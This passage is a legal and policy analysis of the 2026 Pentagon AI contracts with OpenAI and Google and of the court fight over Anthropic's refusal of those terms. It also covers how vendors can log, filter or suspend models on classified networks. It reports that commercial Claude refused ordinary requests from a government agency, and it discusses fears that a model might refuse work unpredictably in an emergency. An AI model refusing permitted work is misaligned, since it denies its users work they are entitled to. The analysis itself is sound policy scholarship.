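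The papers also help identify the type of contract. When OpenAI announced its deal, it did not say whether it was an ordinary procurement contract or an Other Transaction agreement. Biddle describes the classified agreement as an update to the 2025 prototype deal, which the contract database HigherGov lists as an Other Transaction, so the classified deal is probably one too. Google's deal is harder to classify because the company called it an extension of an agreement from November.

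### The terms side by side

| | Anthropic's requested terms | OpenAI, 27 February 2026 | OpenAI's amendment, 2 March 2026 | Google, 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How the wording is known** | Reported, and described by Anthropic | Extracts published by OpenAI; one document released under freedom-of-information law, with redactions | Published by OpenAI | Reported only |
| **General permission** | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "all lawful purposes" | No change | "any lawful government purpose" |
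| **Surveillance** | No mass domestic surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased data | "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| **Weapons** | No fully autonomous weapons, even if lawful | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change | "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
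| **Other limits** | None reported | No high-stakes decisions that legally need human approval; no domestic policing beyond what the law allows | Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement | None reported |
| **Safety filters** | Not public | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | No change | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| **Who interprets the limits** | Anthropic wanted power to enforce them | Mainly the Pentagon | Mainly the Pentagon | The Pentagon; Google has no veto over lawful operations |

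Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, even when the law allowed them. OpenAI and Google agreed to allow lawful uses in general, with some limits. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that both companies nevertheless say they have the same red lines as Anthropic.

Google's wording mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses do not, but Google's weaker verb largely cancels that advantage.

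### "Shall not" and "should not"

Google and the Pentagon agreed that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the listed purposes. In a contract, "should not" normally expresses a preference rather than the duty that "shall not" creates. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that this wording only signals that such uses would be unwelcome. The Pentagon would not breach the contract by using the AI for those purposes.

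Replacing "should" with "shall" would fix only part of the clause. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that "appropriate human oversight" does not require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. An officer who approves a weapon's general instructions in the morning might count as overseeing everything it attacks that day. The grammar also allows "without appropriate human oversight and control" to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so the Pentagon could argue that mass surveillance is acceptable if a person supervises it.

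Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes a further sentence in the agreement that rules out any Google veto over "lawful" government operations. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers decide whether an operation is lawful before anyone at Google hears of it, which limits any freedom the word "lawful" might give Google to object to illegal operations.

OpenAI used stronger verbs, "will not" in its weapons clause and "shall not" in its surveillance clauses. The difficulties come from the conditions attached to these clauses.

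### Limits tied to existing law

OpenAI's weapons clause prohibits the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law, regulation, or policy requires human control, the clause does not apply. The main policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than human control. The clause may therefore apply to few weapons, or none.

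In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) analyzed the clause phrase by phrase and concluded that it adds little to "all lawful purposes". They read the sentence that mentions Directive 3000.09 as a description of the Pentagon's current rules on testing and verification rather than a promise to keep following them. They quote Bullock, who similarly concluded that the Pentagon's only real obligations are to obey the law and its own policy, and that it can change its policy "whenever it wants".

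OpenAI disagrees, saying the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to the current standards even if it later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld make two arguments against this. The first is that OpenAI's published text has no "freezing clause", which fixes the applicable law at a certain date and is common in international investment agreements. Without one, "lawful" normally means lawful when someone acts.

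Howard and Versweyveld's second argument is that, by precedent, OpenAI's contract cannot lock in old law. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the railroad could no longer honour the promise.

The argument from wording is the better of the two. The Mottleys lost because the new law prohibited what the railroad had promised to do, whereas OpenAI is worried about the law becoming more permissive. If Congress allowed more surveillance, the Pentagon could keep a promise to do less without breaking any law or limiting Congress's freedom to legislate. Howard and Versweyveld also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which Congress withdrew favourable accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. The promise did not stop Congress, but the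 Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking it. A well-drafted promise could therefore have some value even after the law changed.

Tillipman takes a middle position in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). She notes that OpenAI's text includes the directive's date, 25 January 2023, which offers limited support for the company's reading. Wording such as "as in effect on" that date would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published any.

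Even if the contract did freeze the law, current law leaves the military a lot of room. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer writes that few statutes restrict the military's choice of weapons and that none of the main ones concern AI. The lawyer imagines autonomous drones waiting around the world to attack a country's leader whenever they determine that this would serve American interests. He or she thinks this should be illegal but expects that the Pentagon could make a respectable argument that it isn't. A court hearing a breach of contract claim might reject that argument, but courts have decided few such cases, so a company could not be confident of winning.

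### What counts as domestic surveillance

American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, including data they would need a warrant to collect themselves. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns that buying enough of this data and analysing it with AI may in effect be mass surveillance. OpenAI's February text restricted only the monitoring of "private information", which did not cover purchased data, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

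The March amendment addressed this gap in two sentences. The first, which opens with "consistent with applicable laws", prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including with commercially acquired data.

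Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the first sentence. "Consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the ban, but could also limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the structure of the text favours the second reading, which leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. The other weakness is the word "intentionally". If an analyst investigates a foreign suspect and the model produces files on 50 Americans along the way, the Pentagon can say it never intended to monitor them. Neither sentence defines "domestic surveillance", so whether the ban applies may depend on how the analyst described the task.

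OpenAI has a good reply to the first point. If the amendment banned only illegal surveillance, its second sentence would be almost pointless, because the government may lawfully buy data. Courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect. The amendment therefore probably prohibits something that the law allows, which makes it the strongest clause OpenAI has published. The reply does not resolve the problem with "intentionally", because the second sentence repeats that condition with the word "deliberate".

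The amendment also covers fewer people than it may appear to. Under the main surveillance statute, a "U.S. person" is chiefly a citizen or a permanent resident. "National" adds a small number of people, mostly from American Samoa. As the former CIA lawyer points out, this wording leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners visiting legally. The lawyer suspects that the Pentagon chose it so that it could use AI to monitor undocumented immigrants.

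The exclusion of intelligence agencies is uncertain too. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use its services without a new agreement, but this promise is not in the two sentences it published. Much military intelligence work also takes place outside those agencies. The former CIA lawyer suggests that the Pentagon could give such a system to Army intelligence, whose handling of information about Americans gets less judicial review.

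### From a breach to a remedy

If the Pentagon broke one of these limits, the lab's options would depend on the type of contract.

The Contract Disputes Act sets out how disputes under an ordinary procurement contract are resolved. The company first submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. If the officer rejects it, the company can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. The company must usually keep working in the meantime, and if it wins, it usually gets money. The government can also end the contract whenever it chooses and order certain changes without the company's consent.

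Ordinary contracts give a lab one advantage, because when an agency buys a commercial product on commercial terms, the starting point is the seller's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy. Tillipman stresses that contractors often restrict how the government uses their products, and that Anthropic's request was less unusual than the Pentagon suggested.

An Other Transaction agreement has no standard procedure for resolving disputes. The parties can copy the one in the Contract Disputes Act, choose an arbitrator or write their own rules. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* has a section on modifications, disputes and termination. If the parties don't agree on a procedure, the company may still be able to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but without an agreed timetable or a right to an early decision.

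OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, but that it does not expect this to happen. It has not published the conditions for termination, such as how much notice it must give or whether the Pentagon would first get a chance to correct the problem. Termination would withdraw the technology from every user, including those who had followed the rules, and could not undo the original breach.

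The government might not let a lab withdraw either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. According to the report, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would therefore use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

A lab may also have little direct power to enforce its limits when it supplies the military through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' technology into its own product. Claude reached the Pentagon through both Anthropic's own pilot agreement and its partnership with Palantir, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Under the Palantir partnership, the Pentagon may have obligations only to Palantir. If a military user then crossed one of Anthropic's red lines, Anthropic might have a claim only against Palantir, and only if their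 private agreement required Palantir to pass the limit on to its customer. Palantir would have to side with either Anthropic, its supplier, or the Pentagon, a much larger client.

### An invented dispute

Suppose a lab has signed terms like OpenAI's, including the March amendment. All the details below are invented.

1. **The use.** On 1 June an analyst at a military command loads purchased phone-location data into the model and asks who has met a suspected foreign agent in Houston. The model returns profiles of 400 people, of whom 350 are American citizens.
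2. **Detection.** On 10 June one of the lab's security-cleared engineers notices the search. If nobody notices, the matter ends here. The engineer can discuss it only with colleagues who also have clearance, and few of the lab's lawyers do.
3. **Interpretation.** The lab tells the Pentagon that the amendment forbids tracking Americans with purchased data. The Pentagon's lawyers reply that the target was the foreign agent, so any tracking of Americans was not deliberate. The analyst keeps working.
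4. **Notice.** On 1 July the lab sends a formal notice, which gives the Pentagon 30 days to correct the breach. On 31 July the Pentagon answers that there is nothing to correct.
5. **The lab's choice.** The lab can continue the service, terminate it for everyone, or try to block similar searches with a filter. The Pentagon objects to the filter because it considers the searches lawful, and the contract does not make clear which term prevails.
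6. **The claim.** The lab continues the service and sues. A judge rules 18 months later that the searches broke the contract.
7. **The remedy.** The lab must now prove what the breach cost it. The Pentagon paid for every search, so the loss is close to zero. The 350 Americans were not parties to the contract and receive nothing.

The lab wins on the law but gains very little. The ruling would help it in the next dispute, and the publicity might embarrass the Pentagon if the court did not seal the case.

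Under Google's reported terms, the claim would probably fail at step 3, because "should not" creates no duty and Google has no veto over lawful operations. Under Anthropic's requested terms, it would be no defence that the search was lawful. But the parties would argue about whether 400 people counted as "mass" surveillance, and Anthropic would first have to find out about the search.

### Whether contracts can carry this load

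Tillipman objects to governing surveillance and lethal force by contract partly because of who interprets the limits. The government interprets them first, and is often the only one to do so at the moment of use. She believes the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's approach partly because it removed the risk that a vendor would disable a system during an operation. The administration is also cutting back its standard procurement rules, which leaves more to negotiate in each contract. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide these questions.

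She thinks the contracts have some value. OpenAI normally could not sue the Pentagon for violating a stranger's constitutional rights by spying on them. But if the Pentagon has promised OpenAI that it will respect those rights, OpenAI can sue if the Pentagon breaks that promise. Even a clause that only restates the law can therefore give OpenAI standing to enforce it, although OpenAI also wants to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

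OpenAI says its critics judge the clauses in isolation. Besides the contract, it relies on technical safeguards, security-cleared staff and cloud-only deployment. It says its red lines are more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract because other labs reduced their models' guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

An absolute prohibition that nobody monitors could easily protect people less than a qualified one with a working filter. In the invented dispute, a filter that blocked the search on 1 June would have done more good than the judge's ruling. But OpenAI qualified its comparison of the contracts with the words "based on what we know", and outsiders cannot check it without seeing both. The filter also depends on the contract. If the Pentagon is entitled to all lawful uses and OpenAI has full discretion over its filters, the two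 rights conflict whenever a filter blocks something lawful. Tillipman notes that the public has not seen the contract language that would resolve this conflict.

OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, but those terms did not become the standard. Two months later, Google reportedly accepted an advisory limit and agreed to adjust its filters on request.

Khlaaf's objection would apply even to an excellent contract. She finds it worrying that private companies have any power to limit a state's conduct in war, since the state bears the legal obligations. This counts against Anthropic's approach as much as OpenAI's, and it supports Tillipman's preference for public law. But Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, so for now there is often no specific limit unless a contract sets one.

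### What a clause needs in order to bind

The former CIA lawyer would write procedural red lines instead of relying on existing statutes. Companies could review new kinds of use and withdraw their product from bad ones. The table combines that idea with fixes for the other weaknesses, using illustrative wording.

| Weakness | Wording that would repair it |
|---|---|
| Advisory verb | "The government shall not use the system to..." |
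| Limit that follows changes in the law | "...whether or not the use is lawful" |
| Undefined surveillance, and "intentionally" | "Surveillance means compiling information about identifiable people in the United States, whatever the purpose of the search" |
| Conflict with "all lawful purposes" | "This clause prevails over every other term" |
| Uses that the company cannot see | "The government shall give cleared reviewers a record of use, and ten days' notice of any new type of use" |
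| Late remedies | "The government shall suspend a disputed use until an independent arbitrator rules, within five days" |
| Integrators | "Any company that supplies the system to the government shall obtain the same promise, which the developer may enforce" |
| Quiet amendment | "No change takes effect until 30 days after the parties report it to the congressional defence committees" |

The definition of surveillance would need exceptions, such as for court-ordered searches and the military's own personnel files, because otherwise routine payroll work could breach the contract.

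The Pentagon would probably resist the suspension rule most, since it would let an outsider interrupt an operation. The parties could limit the rule to searches for information about people in the United States, where a five-day delay is rarely fatal, and have the arbitrator review combat uses afterwards. This would protect against surveillance better than against autonomous weapons, but it would give the company a remedy between doing nothing and withdrawing its model from the whole military.

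The rule on amendments addresses a problem that stronger prohibitions cannot solve, which is that the parties can later agree to weaken them. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms over a weekend, and did so publicly because both wanted people to know. They could weaken those terms just as quickly in a classified amendment. The Pentagon would need OpenAI's consent, but OpenAI may give it if it fears losing the contract or being declared a supply chain risk.

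## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic is the only frontier lab whose leaders refused when the Pentagon told them to drop their limits. The government's response went well beyond ending a contract, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it was legal.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

The lawsuits made an unusual amount of this negotiation public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

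American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not object to these two bans. With them in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and the $200 million prototype award.

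The Pentagon had demanded any lawful use before Hegseth's January memo. In autumn 2025, during talks on whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that someone using it for surveillance might collect more about Americans than they intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

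On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its own orders first in the name of national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans.

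Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its classified deal within hours.

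Civilian agencies began complying the same day, when the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed early the next week. Anthropic and the Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

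### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic twice, under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. One statute requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so the company had to bring two cases.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson |
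| **Statute behind the designation** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Whose sabotage counts** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **Other measures under challenge** | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | None |
| **First ruling** | 26 March: Lin blocks the measures | 8 April: the judges refuse to pause the designation |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

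In San Francisco, Anthropic argued mainly that the government had punished it for speaking, which the First Amendment forbids. To win, it had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the sanctions. The government could still defend itself by proving that it would have imposed them anyway.

Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors raising its risk level. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the two bans had been in place for two years and nobody had called the company a risk until the dispute became public.

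Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the sanctions took effect, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but not forbid contractors to buy the supplier's products for unrelated work. The statute also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the government's records did not show which alternatives he had considered. Lin still accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

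Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over whether the bans covered an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

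The difference between the statutes explains part of this. A San Francisco company that openly publishes its restrictions is hard to describe as an "adversary". Section 4713 covers anyone who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, which is easier to stretch to cover a vendor that sets its own rules. But those words appear beside "sabotage" and "maliciously", and lawyers often interpret a general word by the words around it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

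The two judges also described the same events differently. The government most often cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software vendor about Claude's role in the overseas operation. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to it. These facts make the D.C. Circuit's account of Anthropic as an unreliable supplier look weak, although judges usually give the government more latitude on national security than on other purchases.

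The government's explanations are also hard to reconcile. In Washington it won on the ground that it had excluded Anthropic over a contract term. In San Francisco it said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded from this that accepting the term would not have protected the company. The government could reply that the refusal showed that Anthropic puts its own judgement first and so might also tamper with its product. But that is a large inference from an open refusal and an offer to help the customer leave.

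### Where the dispute stands

Lin's ruling covers Trump's order, the ban on commercial dealings and one of the two designations. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the other designation in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

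On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request in a brief, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop on 21 October. CCIA, a technology trade association, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its complaint is unsurprising because it had backed Anthropic in the case from the start, but the precedent would also affect its members.

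In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The petition was still pending in late November, and by early December there was no public sign of a decision, a settlement or a new Pentagon contract.

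### What the refusal cost and gained

Anthropic's losses are easier to document than its gains, though most of the documented losses are forecasts. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. One business partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it.

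Anthropic told Lin's court that if every sanction stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Lin's injunction stopped the broadest measures within a month, so the real loss is probably much smaller. When the D.C. Circuit judges refused in April to pause the designation, they described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed that risk against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war.

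The sanctions also hurt other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to rebuild government products that contained Claude. A group of 38 people working in AI said the sanctions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

Anthropic also benefited in some ways. Claude briefly topped Apple's US App Store, and former service secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs on Anthropic's side in Washington. The government also kept seeking its technology. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it within weeks of the designation. Anthropic could therefore refuse the Pentagon's terms and still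 sell to parts of the government, but perhaps only because few others could match its product.

The refusal did much less to restrain the military, since OpenAI and then Google signed in Anthropic's place.

### Whether a vendor may limit lawful military use

Hegseth put the Pentagon's main argument most bluntly when he announced the designation, writing that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, and Congress can forbid it, but neither has any say over Anthropic's usage policy. A vendor that bans something the law allows is therefore replacing a public decision with its own.

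Michael's other argument is about reliability. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. No commander would want to wait for the company to answer.

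The fear that Anthropic could switch off its model remotely was not borne out in the San Francisco case. The government did not dispute that, once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Michael's phone call is more awkward for Anthropic. Lin read it as an offer to relax a ban in special cases, and found no evidence that the company had asked for any wider role in operations. Both readings can be true, because a ban with exceptions is more flexible than an absolute one but would have required Anthropic to grant the exceptions.

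In May, Katsas raised a better version of the reliability argument: the military will soon need newer models, and a vendor can train new restrictions into the next one without changing the old one. Rao added that a model is "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon and its cloud providers do test each new Claude before approving it, and they would probably notice a model that refused routine targeting work, but they might miss one that refused only in a rare emergency. The same is true of every other lab's models, so this risk is a reason to test them all and keep a second supplier ready, but not much of a reason to single out the lab that stated its limits in advance.

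Anthropic answers the democratic argument by saying that a company may decline to sell. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he did not claim a right to stop it from using another company's model for surveillance. After the May hearing, *Notice & Comment*, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Hegseth's argument fully justifies ending the relationship, but it does not justify forbidding a company that makes tyres for the Army to use Claude in its accounts department.

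This answer is weaker when the military already depends on the product, because a vendor that pulls out during a war can put soldiers in danger. But a notice period and a duty to help with the transition, which Amodei offered, would address that problem without requiring the vendor to permit every lawful use. If the government cannot do without a product, it can try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Courts have not settled whether that law could force a company to drop its usage terms or retrain a model, but a company could contest such an order on those grounds.

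Amodei's other reply to Michael was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Legislators who let agencies buy commercial data were not thinking of a system that could use the data to assemble a file on everyone in it. "Lawful" therefore includes things that no elected body considered, and the claim that voters have approved them is only partly true.

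The Pentagon can fairly respond that Congress should fill the gap, and that a chief executive has no better claim to fill it than a general. But until Congress acts, someone else will decide. A vendor that withholds its product has much less power than an official who approves a new form of surveillance, because the official uses state power against people who cannot refuse, and can still buy from another vendor. The vendor's decision therefore needs less democratic authority, at least while several labs are competing for the work.

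### Why Anthropic's leaders refused

Employees elsewhere who want their own company to refuse need to know what made Anthropic different. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

Amodei's convictions are the best-supported explanation for the refusal. In January he had published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. His private emails to Michael gave much the same reasons as his public statements, which would be odd if the refusal had been a publicity exercise. But his convictions were narrow. Anthropic accepted offensive cyber operations and entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest during the dispute. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because Claude could not yet do the job reliably, so his position could change as the models improve.

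Corporate structure may have made refusal easier. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated mission against profit. A trust with no financial stake chooses some of those directors. But OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and it signed with the Pentagon the day Anthropic was punished. Nothing in Lin's account of the negotiations suggests that Anthropic's board or the trust forced Amodei to refuse.

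The influence of staff expectations is harder to assess. Many people joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety, and a chief executive who broke one would have expected resignations. On 27 February Amodei sent employees a memo, which The Information later published, that dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and said Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity". He evidently thought his staff cared about those red lines. But the memo came after the refusal, and Lin recounts no petition or threat to resign from inside the company. Staff may have influenced Amodei without saying anything, which would leave no evidence.

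Anthropic's commercial position better explains why it could resist in January than why it still did in late February. The prototype award was small compared with the business that Anthropic later said was at risk, and a reputation for caution helps sell Claude to corporations. Once Hegseth threatened billions of dollars of other revenue, the financial case for signing became much stronger. Anthropic's leaders may have thought he was bluffing or that a court would stop him, and Judge Lin did later block the widest sanctions.

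The leadership's conviction therefore looks like the main cause, with the other three making it easier to act on, although we can't fully separate their effects from one company's decision. That is discouraging for internal ethics advocates at other labs. Turner spent two months looking for someone who could persuade Sundar Pichai, while at Anthropic, Amodei held the objection himself and had the authority to refuse. The limits were also fragile because they depended on him. He was still exchanging drafts with the Pentagon in March, and if he had decided to give up the bans, his employees could have done little except protest or leave.

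### Claude in the war with Iran

The military kept using Claude after Anthropic's refusal. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to replace it, and the model was still in use in the conflict with Iran in April, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. If Claude proposed targets there, as reported, that use may have complied with Anthropic's terms, provided that people made the final decisions.

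Amodei had risked billions of dollars to keep two prohibitions in a contract, but Anthropic could not tell whether military users broke them. Lin found that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military systems. Asking was also risky. When an Anthropic executive asked a vendor about one operation, Michael cited the question in his memo as evidence that the company was hostile.

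## Monitoring and independent audit on classified networks

Anthropic could not check whether its red lines were being followed because Claude was running on computers the company could not access. A lab can supply the same model in other ways, and the method it chooses largely determines what the lab can see and stop afterwards.

### Where the model runs

A vendor can see the most about how its model is used when the model runs on the vendor's own cloud. Every request reaches the vendor's computers, so the vendor can keep a log and run classifiers, smaller programs that flag or block suspicious requests. In a connected system on government premises, the computers are in a government building but have a permanent link to the vendor. In an air-gapped system, the vendor hands over a copy of the model, and the government or one of its contractors runs it with no outside link.

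| | Vendor's own cloud | Connected system on government premises | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the vendor log use?** | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Yes, while the link works | No |
| **Can it update filters?** | Yes, at once | Yes, while the link works | Only if the operator installs the update |
| **Can it suspend service?** | Yes | Yes, while the link works | No, but it can withhold the next version |

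The connected system is less secure for the vendor than it appears in the table, because the government controls the building and the link. A vendor that loses the link can't switch the model off unless the software is designed to stop when it loses contact, and few commanders would accept software that shuts down this way in a war.

Refusal training works in all three settings because it changes the model itself. The refusals that the D.C. Circuit held against Anthropic did not require a connection to the company. But on an air-gapped system, the vendor never learns that the model refused, and the vendor may also agree to train the next version to refuse less.

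A promise of "API access only" does not show which setting applies. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Users with only API access do not hold the model's files, which makes it harder for them to retrain the model or install it in a weapon. But the server that receives the requests may be inside the classified network. If so, the requests never leave that network, and the vendor's ordinary staff see no more than they would with an air-gapped system.

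The term "cloud" is also ambiguous in this way, because it can include the separate clouds that Amazon and Microsoft run for secret government work. These have cleared staff and no connection to the internet, so a lab cannot monitor a model there from its own offices.

Secrecy rules also make it easier to move information into a classified network than out of it. A new filter can go in after security checks, but a log of what users asked may be classified and have to stay there. A lab could therefore update its filters without knowing what they had missed.

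### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A vendor with full technical control of a system may still not check how its customers use it. An Israeli military intelligence unit stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's commercial cloud for about three years, and Microsoft says it learned this from a newspaper.

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. In late 2021 its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving secret intelligence material to the company's cloud, Azure. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Intelligence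 sources told the reporters that the unit had used the calls to help prepare air strikes. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli military work once, after protests by employees and earlier press reports. It interviewed dozens of staff and examined documents, with help from an outside firm it did not name. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. The Guardian later reported that senior executives feared some staff in Israel had not been open about what they knew.

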